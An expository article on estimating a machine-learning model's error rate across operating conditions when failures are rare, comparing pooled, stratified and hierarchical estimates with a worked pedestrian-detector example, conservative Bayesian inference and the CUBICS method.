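# Broad or narrow operating conditions: estimating a machine-learning model's error rate when failures are few

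## Error rates, operating conditions and the running example

A machine-learning model's error rate is the probability that it gives a wrong response when one is required. Engineers fit such a model to examples rather than writing out its rules, and some mistakes remain however long they work on it. Anyone deciding whether a model is fit for use therefore needs to estimate how often it fails, usually by running it on test cases and counting the failures.

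A camera system that finds pedestrians reliably at noon may miss more of them at night or in fog, so a single error rate may not describe any of these conditions well. Sorting the test results by condition helps, but a model good enough to deploy rarely fails, so some conditions have only a handful of failures and others have none. Assessors disagree about how finely to sort the results and what to do about conditions with almost no data.

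### Demands and failures

Most of the vocabulary comes from software reliability engineering. A *demand* is one occasion on which the model must respond correctly, and the assessor records it as a success or a failure. The *failure probability*, or error rate, is the chance that a demand ends in failure. Standards for systems that act only on demand, such as the protection systems of nuclear power plants, use this measure. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies it to large language models.

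Someone has to decide what counts as one demand. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. They count each decision of the monitor as a demand, not each camera or laser reading that feeds into it. For a chatbot, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues count a whole task, which may take several prompts, because the prompts in a conversation depend on each other.

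The assessor also needs a rule for what counts as failure. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that read a chemical's official hazard statements off a web page, and counted an answer as correct only if its statements exactly matched the official record. The weakest model failed 30 times, each time by leaving out a statement. If the rule had allowed one omission, that model's score on the same answers would have been very different.

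### Cells, partitions and profiles

The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the whole range of conditions in which a system should work. The term comes from automated driving, where ISO (2023), the international standards body, uses it for the specific conditions in which a driving system is designed to function. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, includes among these conditions limits on environment, geography and time of day.

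An *operating condition*, or *cell*, is one class of situations inside the ODD, such as rain at night. A *partition* divides the ODD into cells so that every demand falls into exactly one. It is coarse if the cells are few and broad, and fine if they are many and narrow. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) build partitions in *CUBICS* by crossing features: rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells. Each additional two-valued feature doubles the number of cells, so a total of ten such features gives 1,024.

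Ideally, the error rate is about the same everywhere inside a cell. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, turns this into a stopping rule that he calls the uniformity hypothesis, under which testers keep dividing until the failure rate is likely to be equal across samples from the same class. He concedes that testers with realistic resources can hardly do this systematically. A cell for rain, for example, includes both drizzle and cloudbursts, so in practice a cell's error rate is still an average, though over a narrower range of situations than the whole ODD.

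The *operational profile* is the share of demands in real use that falls in each cell. Write p_k for the share of cell k and θ_k for its error rate. The overall error rate is then

θ = p₁θ₁ + p₂θ₂ + … + p_Kθ_K = Σ p_k θ_k.

This is an identity, so it holds for the true rates under any partition. Uncertainty arises when the assessor uses estimates in place of the true rates and shares. Wiesbrock gives a simple example, using accuracy instead of error. A classifier recognises 85% of dogs and 95% of cats. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the classifier's accuracy there is 3/7 × 85% + 4/7 × 95% = 90.7%. A tester who used 900 cats and 100 dogs would measure 94%.

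### A pedestrian detector in four conditions

Suppose a pedestrian detector, a model that marks people in camera images, is tested on 10,000 demands. Each demand contains a pedestrian, and the detector fails if it misses the pedestrian. The figures are made up. The rain and fog categories each include day and night, and a demand with both rain and fog counts as fog.

| Cell | Demands | Share of demands | Misses | Miss rate |
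|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 7,000 | 70% | 35 | 0.5% |
| Clear night | 2,000 | 20% | 30 | 1.5% |
| Rain | 950 | 9.5% | 19 | 2.0% |
| Fog | 50 | 0.5% | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 10,000 | 100% | 84 | 0.84% |

Suppose also that the mix of conditions in the test matches the mix in use, so that the shares in the table are the operational profile. The identity then gives 0.70 × 0.5% + 0.20 × 1.5% + 0.095 × 2.0% + 0.005 × 0% = 0.84%.

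Dividing all 84 misses by all 10,000 demands gives the same figure. This simpler calculation ignores the cells and produces the *pooled estimate*. The *stratified estimate* is the set of separate cell rates, which the assessor can weight by the operational profile to get a total. The two totals agree here because the test mix matches the operational profile; with a different profile, they would generally differ.

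### Zero misses in fog

Fog has the best record in the table, but the test provides the least information about it. If the true miss rate in fog were p, and the demands were independent of each other, the chance of 50 successes in a row would be (1 − p)^50. A detector with a miss rate of 2.0% in fog, the same as in rain and four times the rate on a clear day, would therefore still have a 36% chance of completing the fog test without a miss.

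The assessor sets the upper bound at the miss rate that would give only a 5% chance, by convention, of seeing no misses in 50 demands. Solving (1 − p)^50 = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8%. At the 95% level, the 50 demands are therefore compatible with any miss rate from zero to nearly twelve times the clear-day rate.

The tester can approximate the bound without taking a fiftieth root. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so after n demands without a failure the bound is roughly 3/n, which is 6% for fog. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons reading reports of more than 30 patients operated on without complications. By the same rule, the tester would need about 600 fog demands without a miss to bring the bound down to 0.5%.

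Using the bound as an estimate of the error rate can do harm. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe a newborn, the daughter of one of them, who was the first to test positive in a screening programme for metabolic disorders after about 13,000 correct negatives. With their best estimate of the test's false-positive rate, 1 in 14,000, the chance that the child has the disorder is 5.3%. With the rule-of-three bound, 3/13,000, the chance is 1.8%, which understates the child's risk because the bound overstates the false-positive rate.

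### Binomial intervals

When a cell contains failures, the assessor can bound its error rate from above and below. If the demands are independent and share one error rate p, the number of failures in n demands follows the binomial distribution. The probability of exactly f failures is then C(n, f) p^f (1 − p)^(n − f), where C(n, f) is the number of ways to choose f demands out of n. A 95% *confidence interval* contains the values of p under which the observed count would not be too surprising.

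In rain, there were 19 misses in 950 demands, which gives an interval of 1.2% to 3.1%. If the true rate were at the lower end, the chance of 19 or more misses would be 2.5%. If it were at the upper end, the chance of 19 or fewer would be 2.5%. The 95% describes the method, which over many repeated tests produces intervals that contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

The same calculation gives intervals of 0.35% to 0.69% for clear day and 1.0% to 2.1% for clear night. The detector is clearly better on a clear day than on a clear night or in rain. It is unclear whether rain is harder than a clear night, because their intervals mostly overlap and the gap between the estimates is small enough to be due to chance.

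Testers often use a quicker formula. For small rates and large samples, Wiesbrock gives p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂/n), where p̂ is the observed rate. For rain, this gives 1.1% to 2.9%, close to the exact answer. For fog, it gives 0 ± 0, which would mean that 50 demands were enough to show with certainty that the error rate is zero. The formula is therefore unsuitable for a cell without failures.

All these intervals are too narrow if several demands come from the same scene, because these demands tend to succeed or fail together. Tunctürk and colleagues had 267 usable answers about only nine chemicals, and put the effective number of independent demands between 9 and 267.

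### The Beta prior and its update

In Bayesian statistics, the assessor describes the unknown error rate by a probability distribution, stated before the test (the *prior*) and revised afterwards (the *posterior*). The usual choice for a rate is the Beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), with mean *a*/(*a* + *b*). Winkler and colleagues interpret a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior as roughly equivalent to having already seen *a* failures in *a* + *b* demands. After the test, the posterior is Beta(*a* + failures, *b* + successes).

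For fog, an assessor who treats every error rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely starts from Beta(1, 1). After 50 successes and no failures, this becomes Beta(1, 51), which has a mean of 1/52, or 1.9%, and puts 95% of its probability below 5.7%. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes the safety methods behind a BMW driving system, uses the same calculation for three sensors that miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians. The estimated miss rates are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, so even the sensor with no misses gets a rate above zero.

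The same prior gives means of 0.51% for clear day, 1.5% for clear night and 2.1% for rain, all close to the observed rates. Fog has moved from the best of the four cells to the second worst with no new demands, almost entirely because of the prior. With Beta(0.5, 0.5), another common way to express ignorance, the mean for fog is about 1.0%, roughly half its value under the previous prior, while the mean for clear day stays at 0.51%.

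Actual prior knowledge can matter even more. Winkler and colleagues discuss a standard example in which a new contrast agent for X-ray images has caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk. With a prior built around the older agent's known risk of 0.15%, the corresponding bound falls to 0.11%. They conclude that an assessor who has seen no failures should put what is really known into the prior and be open about doing so. For fog, such knowledge could come from the other three cells, which is where hierarchical models get their priors.

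### Uniform cells or enough data

Dividing the ODD more finely makes the error rate within each cell more uniform but leaves less data to estimate it. Pooling all 10,000 demands gives a binomial interval of 0.67% to 1.04% for the overall rate. That interval is narrow, but the observed rates of all four cells lie outside it. An assessor who suspects that fog is worse at night than by day might split the fog cell in two. With 25 demands and no misses in each half, the upper bound would rise from 5.8% for the whole cell to 11% for each half.

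Real test sets can have fewer examples of a condition than this. Herd and colleagues sorted a detector's results on a large collection of driving images by weather and time of day, and found 4,242 people in clear daylight, 375 in rain at night and 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. The detector missed 17 of those 22, compared with about a third of the people in clear daylight, which is some reason not to trust a record of no failures in fog. They had only one example of a truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it.

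Very fine partitions leave most cells with no data. The worked example in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) divides an input space with only two dimensions into a 250 by 250 grid, which has 62,500 cells. According to *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), when cells are that small, most of the empty ones will stay empty however much data arrives.

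Assessors handle this trade-off in three ways. Some report one overall rate, or rates for a few broad conditions. With one overall rate, fog gets the same 0.84% as every other condition. Others estimate a separate rate for every cell, which gives fog a rate of 0% with an upper bound of 5.8%. Others use *partial pooling*, in which a hierarchical model estimates each cell's rate from its own data and partly from the other cells' data. This pulls the estimate for fog away from zero and toward a common value.

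## The case for one overall rate or a few broad conditions

An assessor can report one overall rate without believing that the model is equally reliable at clear noon and on a foggy night, though a common objection to pooling is that it treats the two as the same. Whether pooling is justified depends on how the tester chose the demands.

### Random draws from use

Suppose the tester draws each demand independently and at random from the operational profile. Each demand falls in cell k with probability p_k and then fails with probability θ_k, so its total chance of failing is Σ p_k θ_k, the overall rate θ. The number of failures in n demands therefore follows the binomial distribution with rate θ exactly, however much the cells differ. A detector that misses 0.84% of pedestrians in every condition and one with the four different rates of the running example would produce the same distribution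 of total misses over 10,000 random demands.

The pooled estimate is therefore *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many repeated tests is θ. The interval of 0.67% to 1.04% for the pedestrian detector is also valid for the average error rate, though not for the rate in any one cell. The assessor doesn't need a list of cells, a weather label on each image or an estimate of the operational profile, because random drawing gives each condition its proper weight.

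### The variance split

Sorting by condition might still be worthwhile if it made the overall estimate more precise. Score each demand 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The variance of one score is θ(1 − θ), and it splits into two parts:

θ(1 − θ) = Σ p_k θ_k(1 − θ_k) + Σ p_k(θ_k − θ)².

The left-hand sum, θ − Σ p_k θ_k², is the average variance within cells. The right-hand sum, Σ p_k θ_k² − θ², is the variance between cells. Together they add up to the total variance, θ − θ².

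A tester can remove the between-cell part by fixing the number of demands in each cell in proportion to its share of use, rather than leaving the number from rain or fog to chance. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) gives the standard proof that this design does at least as well as simple random sampling when the cells are large. *Rank-Reliable Teacher-Guided Fitness Approximation for Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (2026) adds that dividing cells further never reduces the between-cell part. In principle, then, finer cells can only help the overall estimate.

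In practice, dividing the demands into narrow cells improves the estimate of the overall rate very little when failures are rare. If the observed rates in the running example are the true ones, the total variance is 0.00833 and the between-cell part is 0.00003 (about 0.4%). Removing that part lowers the standard error of the overall rate from 0.0913 to 0.0911 percentage points. The tester could get the same improvement by adding 36 random demands to the original 10,000.

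The gain is small because the between-cell share of the variance shrinks as the error rate θ falls. If the ratios between the cells stay the same, the between-cell part is proportional to θ², while the within-cell part is roughly proportional to θ. For a much worse detector that missed 30% of pedestrians, with the same ratios, the between-cell part would be 18% of the total. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) similarly concludes that a large reduction in variance "cannot be expected" from proportional sampling.

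There is an exception when failures are concentrated in a small share of demands. If 1% of demands had a miss rate of 84% and the rest had no misses, the overall rate would still be 0.84%, but differences between cells would account for 84% of the variance. Such cells would be very useful, but the tester would have to know in advance where the model nearly always fails. Weather and time of day are seldom that informative, and *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) warns that stratifying often works poorly when the variables that define the cells are only weakly related to the errors.

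### False findings among many cells

Looking at each cell separately can also suggest differences that don't exist. Suppose a tester divides 10,000 demands evenly among 100 cells, and the true error rate is 1% in every cell. The chance of no failures in 100 demands is 0.99^100, or 37%, so about 37 cells will have no failures. The chance of four or more failures is 1.8%, so about two cells will show an error rate of 4% or higher. The tester could conclude that the model is flawless in a third of its conditions and dangerous in a couple of others, even though its true error rate is the same in all of them.

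Confidence intervals don't solve this problem. Four failures in 100 demands give a 95% interval of 1.1% to 9.9%, which excludes the true rate. There is an 84% chance that at least one of the 100 cells produces such a result.

The assessor can guard against these false alarms with the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the acceptable 5% chance of a false alarm by the number of cells. A cell would then need seven failures before the assessor could call it worse than 1%. But a cell with a true rate of 4% would reach seven failures only 11% of the time, so the correction would also miss most of the bad cells.

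With four cells of 2,500 demands each, the problem mostly goes away. If the true rate were 1% everywhere, the observed rates would nearly all lie between 0.6% and 1.4%. A cell with a true rate of 4% would have about 100 failures, compared with about 25 at a rate of 1%.

In the running example, an assessor could merge clear night, rain and fog into one broad condition, with 49 misses in 3,000 demands. Its miss rate is 1.6%, with an interval of 1.2% to 2.2%, well above the clear-day interval of 0.35% to 0.69%. The reason to merge is that it keeps the one difference the test clearly established and drops the comparison between rain and clear night, which was inconclusive.

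A study of Waymo's driverless taxis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, shows the same problem in real data. The institute compared about 50 million miles of Waymo driving in four cities with human driving there. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, partly because of the small sample.

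The whole comparison includes only 64 Waymo crashes in driverless operation. That is enough to put the overall rate between about 1.0 and 1.6 crashes per million miles, far below the human rate, but too few for a useful estimate in a city with few miles. However, the overall figure of 68% doesn't show the gap between San Francisco and Phoenix, which may well be real.

### Driving to safety

Data are much scarcer when the failures are deaths. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. They used a single failure rate per mile for all roads and weather.

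In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the rule of three, a car would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Testers need more data once failures occur. To estimate a failure rate to within 20%, a tester needs to see about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 failures, whatever the rate is. If the cars are only somewhat safer than people, showing the difference takes even more driving. The table gives the miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated at 95% confidence. The mileage in the last row also gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists.

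| Aim of the test | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate equal to the human rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% below the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot establish safety by test-driving alone before releasing the cars. Their figures also favor broad conditions over narrow ones, because an assessor who wanted the same assurance about deaths separately in each of ten conditions would need 275 million miles without a death in each, or 2.75 billion in total.

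When they wrote, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* that Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has now reached 271 million miles without a driver. That is close to the 275 million in the table, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths over the whole distance. For injuries, 271 million miles is well beyond the 161 million needed to show a 20% improvement. By Waymo's count, its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. One overall comparison is therefore practical today for injuries, though still hard for deaths.

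### Conservative Bayesian inference

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out what engineers know before the road test. A Bayesian assessor can use that knowledge, but a full prior gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone has evidence for that much detail. *Conservative Bayesian inference* (CBI) needs only a partial prior. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) ask the assessor for three numbers: an engineering goal ε, which is the failure rate the developers aimed for; the assessor's confidence c, before the road test, that the car meets this goal; and a floor ℓ, which is the lowest rate any car could achieve given that tyres burst and engines fail.

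Infinitely many priors fit these three numbers. Suppose the assessor wants to claim that the failure rate is at most b, a bound less demanding than ε. CBI finds the prior that fits the numbers and leaves the least confidence in this claim after the test. Any fuller prior the assessor could have justified would support the claim at least as strongly.

If the car has driven n miles without a failure, this worst-case prior has only two points. It puts probability c on ε itself, because among the rates that meet the goal this is the one that makes a clean record least likely. It puts the remaining 1 − c just above b, where the claim is false but a clean record is still as likely as it can be. Bayes' rule then gives the confidence in the claim as

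c(1 − ε)^n / [c(1 − ε)^n + (1 − c)(1 − b)^n].

Zhao and colleagues set b at the death rate for human drivers and ε at a hundredth of it. With 90% prior confidence in the goal, the car needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence in the claim. With 10% prior confidence, it needs 476 million. By the same formula, CBI requires less driving than the 275 million miles of *Driving to Safety* only if the assessor starts out at least about 49% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than people. At 95% prior confidence, CBI requires no driving. An assessor therefore has to defend the prior confidence c at least as carefully as the mileage, for example with results from simulation, checks on the car's safety subsystems and the record of similar systems.

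Once a death has occurred, conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) can require more miles than a uniform prior. Zhao and colleagues find that, with one death, an assessor claiming at most 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles needs 1.15 billion miles under a uniform prior and 3.88 billion under CBI with 90% prior confidence. With 43 deaths and a bound of 0.87, the assessor needs 6.4 billion miles under the uniform prior and 79 billion under CBI.

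The increase comes from the floor on the failure rate, set at one fatal failure in 10^15 miles. A car at that rate would almost never have had the observed death, so the worst-case prior moves probability c from ε to the floor, ℓ. This makes the death strong evidence that the car is not one of the good ones. The floor made no difference before the death, but after it, raising the floor to one failure in 10^12 miles would cut the requirement from 3.88 billion miles to about 2.2 billion. Popov (2026), in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, calls the method "brittle" because of this sensitivity to a few accidents.

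### Recent defences of the method

Defenders of CBI reply that its severe results show how little the assessor's evidence rules out. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, compared a full uniform prior with a partial version of it, which fixes only the probability that the failure rate lies in each of three ranges. To support a claim that the software had a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands, the full prior required 4,602 demands without a failure, and the partial version required 46,861. With one failure, the figures were 9,229 and 52,320. Most of the apparent strength of the full prior's result therefore came from details of the prior that an assessor could seldom justify.

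In *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, Popov (2025) found that pooled predictions, including those from CBI, can be too optimistic when conditions vary. Salako and Muhammad also address this finding in their 2026 paper on operational data, replying that CBI guarantees a worst-case result only for the statistical model and evidence that the assessor used. In their view, Popov's CBI results would have been conservative if the calculation had included the operating conditions.

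That reply supports the mathematics better than it supports pooling. In their own example, a car's safety monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Before any failure, an assessor who merges the two types needs exactly as many successful demands as one who separates them. After one failure, an assessor who knows its type can need about 10^13 further successes to restore confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as the merged calculation requires. Merging can therefore be badly optimistic after a failure. When the assessor doesn't know the types, Salako and Muhammad suggest calculating confidence for every possible division of the failures between the two types and reporting the lowest result.

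### The mix in use and the decision about fog

The case for one overall rate depends on drawing test demands from the same distribution as demands in use. If the tester drives mostly in good weather, the binomial interval is valid for good weather but may be wrong for the service as a whole.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how much more testing a change of conditions could require. In their example, a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, enough to claim with 95% confidence that its death rate there is no higher than that of human drivers. The company wants to make the same claim in a second city. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, the car needs no more driving. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, the car needs about 19 million more miles without a death in the second city. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more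 than twice the original test.

Demands must also be independent, and a long run in easy conditions violates this. Salako and Muhammad modelled an assessor who has some doubt about independence. As the failure-free record grew, the assessor's worst-case confidence first rose and then fell toward zero, because a long run in easy conditions could also explain a very long failure-free record.

Even when the mix is right, the overall rate is of little use to an operator deciding whether to run the service on a foggy morning. Fog accounts for only 0.5% of demands in the running example. If the detector missed 20% of pedestrians in fog and kept its observed rates elsewhere, its overall miss rate would be 0.94%, well within the interval of 0.67% to 1.04%. Suspending the service in fog would lower the overall rate by only a tenth of a percentage point, although it would prevent misses in a fifth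 of encounters with pedestrians in fog. The operator needs the miss rate in fog, and the only direct evidence about it is the 50 fog demands, which give an upper bound of 5.8%.

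## The case for many narrow conditions

Even a separate error rate for fog may be too broad for the operator's decision, since thin mist at noon and dense fog before dawn may call for different choices. A rate is a good guide to a decision only if it is about the same in all the situations the decision covers, which is more plausible for a narrow condition than for a broad one.

### Rates that survive a change in the mix

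A broad cell's error rate depends on the mix of situations inside it. Suppose the pedestrian detector misses 1% of people in drizzle and 6% in cloudbursts, and drizzle accounts for 80% of the rain demands. The miss rate for rain is then 2.0%, as in the running example. In a town where cloudbursts account for half of the rain demands, it would be 3.5%, although the detector hasn't changed. An assessor who had estimated the rates for drizzle and cloudbursts separately could reuse both in the new town and would only need to update the share of demands in each condition.

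A system can also meet a requirement on average while working badly for one group of people. Wiesbrock imagines a railway system that may miss at most 1 in 10^8 people on the tracks. It misses 1 in 10^10 people with light skin and 2 in 10^8 people with dark skin. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about 1 in 10^8, so the system roughly meets the requirement. Yet it misses people with dark skin 200 times as often as people with light skin, and at twice the permitted rate. Wiesbrock would apply the requirement to each group separately, with a realistic mix of the other conditions within each.

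Which conditions matter depends on what the model is used for. Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, measured how far a tester could reword a programming task before a language model's answer went wrong. They tested four models, all several years old, and found that less rewording was enough to cause a wrong answer on complex tasks and on advanced topics such as multi-threading. An assessor of a code-generating model might therefore divide demands by topic and complexity.

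### How CUBICS estimates each cell

Herd and colleagues designed CUBICS for components that run in *shadow mode*, in which a component processes real sensor data but does not affect the vehicle's behaviour, so the assessor can collect successes and failures safely. CUBICS assumes a roughly constant failure rate within each combination of features, such as a dry, windy night.

For a cell with r successes and s failures, the method divides a total weight of 1 into three parts:

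belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2).

The 2 is the weight of the prior, equivalent to two demands. The estimated success rate is belief + a × uncertainty, where a is the *base rate*, the success rate that the assessor would assume without any data. Setting a = 0.5 gives the same result as the Beta(1, 1) prior, so the estimated miss rate for fog in the running example is again 1.9%, with an uncertainty of 2/52, or 0.038.

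When a vehicle can't identify its cell with certainty, CUBICS divides each outcome among the possible cells. If the vehicle estimates an 80% chance of clear weather and a 20% chance of fog, one miss adds 0.8 of a failure to the clear cell and 0.2 to the fog cell.

This rule doesn't use the miss as evidence about the weather. Suppose the vehicle assigns a 20% probability to fog and 80% to clear weather, and the detector misses 10% of people in fog and 1% in clear weather. By Bayes' rule, the probability of fog after a miss is 0.2 × 0.10 / (0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.01), or 71%, but CUBICS still assigns most of the failure to clear weather. When the vehicle is often unsure of the conditions, the rule therefore underestimates the error rate in hard conditions and overestimates it in easy ones.

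To get an overall rate, CUBICS weights each cell's estimate by the estimated share of demands in that cell. In its general form, the method calculates these shares by multiplying separate beliefs about each feature, which assumes the features are independent. Fog is more common at dawn than in the afternoon, so multiplying the share of fog by the share of dawn would understate how often the two occur together. An assessor with enough data can avoid this by counting the combinations directly.

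### Results on simulated and real data

Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 demands in eight cells with known failure rates, which were highest on rainy, windy nights. The estimates approached the true rates but remained less certain in the rarer cells. However, the failure rate in each cell was constant, and each demand's cell was always known. The simulation confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold, but it doesn't test those assumptions or the rule for dividing outcomes.

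They tested YOLOv12, an object detector, on the 10,000 validation images of BDD100K, a public collection of real driving images. They measured *recall*, the share of people in the images that the detector finds (one minus the miss rate). The table gives their results for all 24,650 people and for three of the cells.

| Condition | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
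| All conditions | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The problem in fog is not visible in the pooled figure, which would rise only from 65.32% to 65.36% if the 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk were left out. When Herd and colleagues combined the cells into a total, they got the same 65.3%, with about 21 times the uncertainty of the pooled estimate.

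They treat fog at dawn or dusk as a condition where recall looks adequate but the evidence is thin, and suggest either restricting use or testing more. But a 95% binomial interval for recall in this condition runs from about 8% to 45%, well below the overall figure. The interval is too narrow if several of the 22 people were in the same image, but the detector probably does much worse there than elsewhere, which is a good reason to bar its use in such fog until it improves.

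Twenty-two people were enough only because the detector missed so many of them. If it had detected all 22, the assessor would have learned even less than from the 50 fog demands without a failure in the running example.

The results also suggest that weather and time of day are not the main causes of this detector's misses, since it missed 35% of people even in clear daylight. Herd and colleagues note that some people in the images are distant or mostly hidden, and that misses may cluster in narrower conditions, such as dark clothing at night. A cell that includes both a pedestrian a few metres away and one half-hidden down the road is far from uniform, so the assessor would have to divide it by distance and visibility as well.

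### Wrong priors and wrong labels

Herd and colleagues checked how much the prior's base rate affects estimated recall. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 moved the estimate for clear days from just 64.99% to 65.03%. In fog at dawn or dusk, the estimate moved from 21.7% to 28.3%. Even there, the data on 22 people mostly outweighed the prior, which had the weight of two people.

The prior matters far more for the single truck that appeared in fog at night, which the detector missed. The observed recall is 0%, while CUBICS gives 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67. Herd and colleagues see this as an advantage because the method avoids a firm conclusion from one example and shows that more tests are needed. The warning is useful, but the 33% comes entirely from the base rate of 0.5. A base rate of 0.1 would give 7%, and 0.9 would give 60%. The detector found about 66% of trucks overall, but CUBICS does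 not use this figure unless the assessor builds it into the base rate.

They also simulated errors in the weather labels by moving up to half of the clear-day results into two harder cells, snow at night and fog at dawn or dusk. The snow estimate changed only moderately because that cell already had plenty of data, but the fog estimate changed visibly after even a small transfer. By their counts, moving 1% of the clear-day results, or about 42 people, would raise the estimated recall in fog from 25% to 51%.

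Herd and colleagues conclude that wrong labels mainly make the method behave more like a pooled estimate, without making it overconfident. They report that uncertainty rose as they moved more results into a cell. This is hard to reconcile with their formula, under which the 42 extra people would cut the uncertainty in fog from 0.083 to 0.030. A small labelling error could therefore make a rare and dangerous condition look safer and better tested than it is.

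### How far to refine

CUBICS assumes a constant failure rate within each cell but has no rule for deciding when a cell is narrow enough. Wiesbrock's uniformity hypothesis, adapted from conventional software testing, provides one. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) explains the original idea with a car's brakes. The tester divides speed into ranges such as 0–5 and 5–30 km/h, and assumes that a test at 3.1 km/h will have the same result as one at 4.9 km/h. If so, one test per range is enough.

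A machine-learning model may succeed on one image and fail on another that looks almost the same. The adapted hypothesis therefore requires only that the *probability* of failure be the same throughout a cell. The tester needs many demands in each cell to estimate that probability.

When failures are rare, the tester can seldom check whether a cell is uniform. The clear-night cell in the running example has 30 misses in 2,000 demands. Suppose half of the demands were on lit streets, with 10 misses, and half were on unlit streets, with 20. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 10% of the time, so the tester couldn't be confident that unlit streets are harder. The tester would have to rely mostly on engineering judgement to decide whether to divide the cell.

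Wiesbrock nevertheless advises testers to model the ODD "at as fine a granularity as possible". His first reason is that any approximation of the real population of situations is better than none. This is a reason to prefer a rough model to no model, but it doesn't follow that a finer model is always better.

His second reason comes from experiments. *On a Systematic Test of ML-Based Systems* (Grube, Massah and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways of selecting test cases and finds that the make-up of the test set strongly affects the results. Wiesbrock and Großmann describe a similar experiment with a network that classifies pedestrians, whose developer had measured an accuracy of about 95.5%. Test sets that gave every combination of attributes equal weight produced a clearly different figure. Matching the frequency of each attribute brought the result closer to 95.5%, and modelling how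 the attributes occur together as well brought it closer still. These experiments show the value of weighting the cells correctly, but they don't compare coarse cells with fine ones.

The advice makes more sense as a way to generate test cases. A tester who draws cases at random from a detailed model of the ODD can pool the results into one overall rate, so no cell needs enough data for its own estimate. More detail can then make the test set more realistic, if the tester can estimate how often each additional cell occurs in operation.

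Estimating the failure rate separately for every cell takes many more tests. Wiesbrock and Großmann calculate that checking a claimed failure rate of 5% to within half a percentage point takes 9,326 tests in a single cell, even if the tester accepts a 20% risk of each kind of error. For 1,024 cells, the total would be about 9.5 million tests. They call the number required for a whole ODD "excessively large" and suggest generating test cases by simulation and using more efficient estimators. Wiesbrock also allows testers to merge classes, such as three shades of green, when they use the model to check training data and fine labelling would take too long.

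### Cells with a single correct answer

An earlier reliability model, from Zhao, Huang and colleagues' *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021), used much smaller cells. It divided the space of possible inputs directly, without using named conditions such as rain. It relied on the observation that images of different classes in real collections are always at least some minimum distance apart. If a cell is small enough compared with this distance, every input in it should have the same correct label. Once testers know that label, they can run the classifier on random inputs from the cell and count the wrong answers. They can test as many inputs as their computers can handle, without paying anyone to label them.

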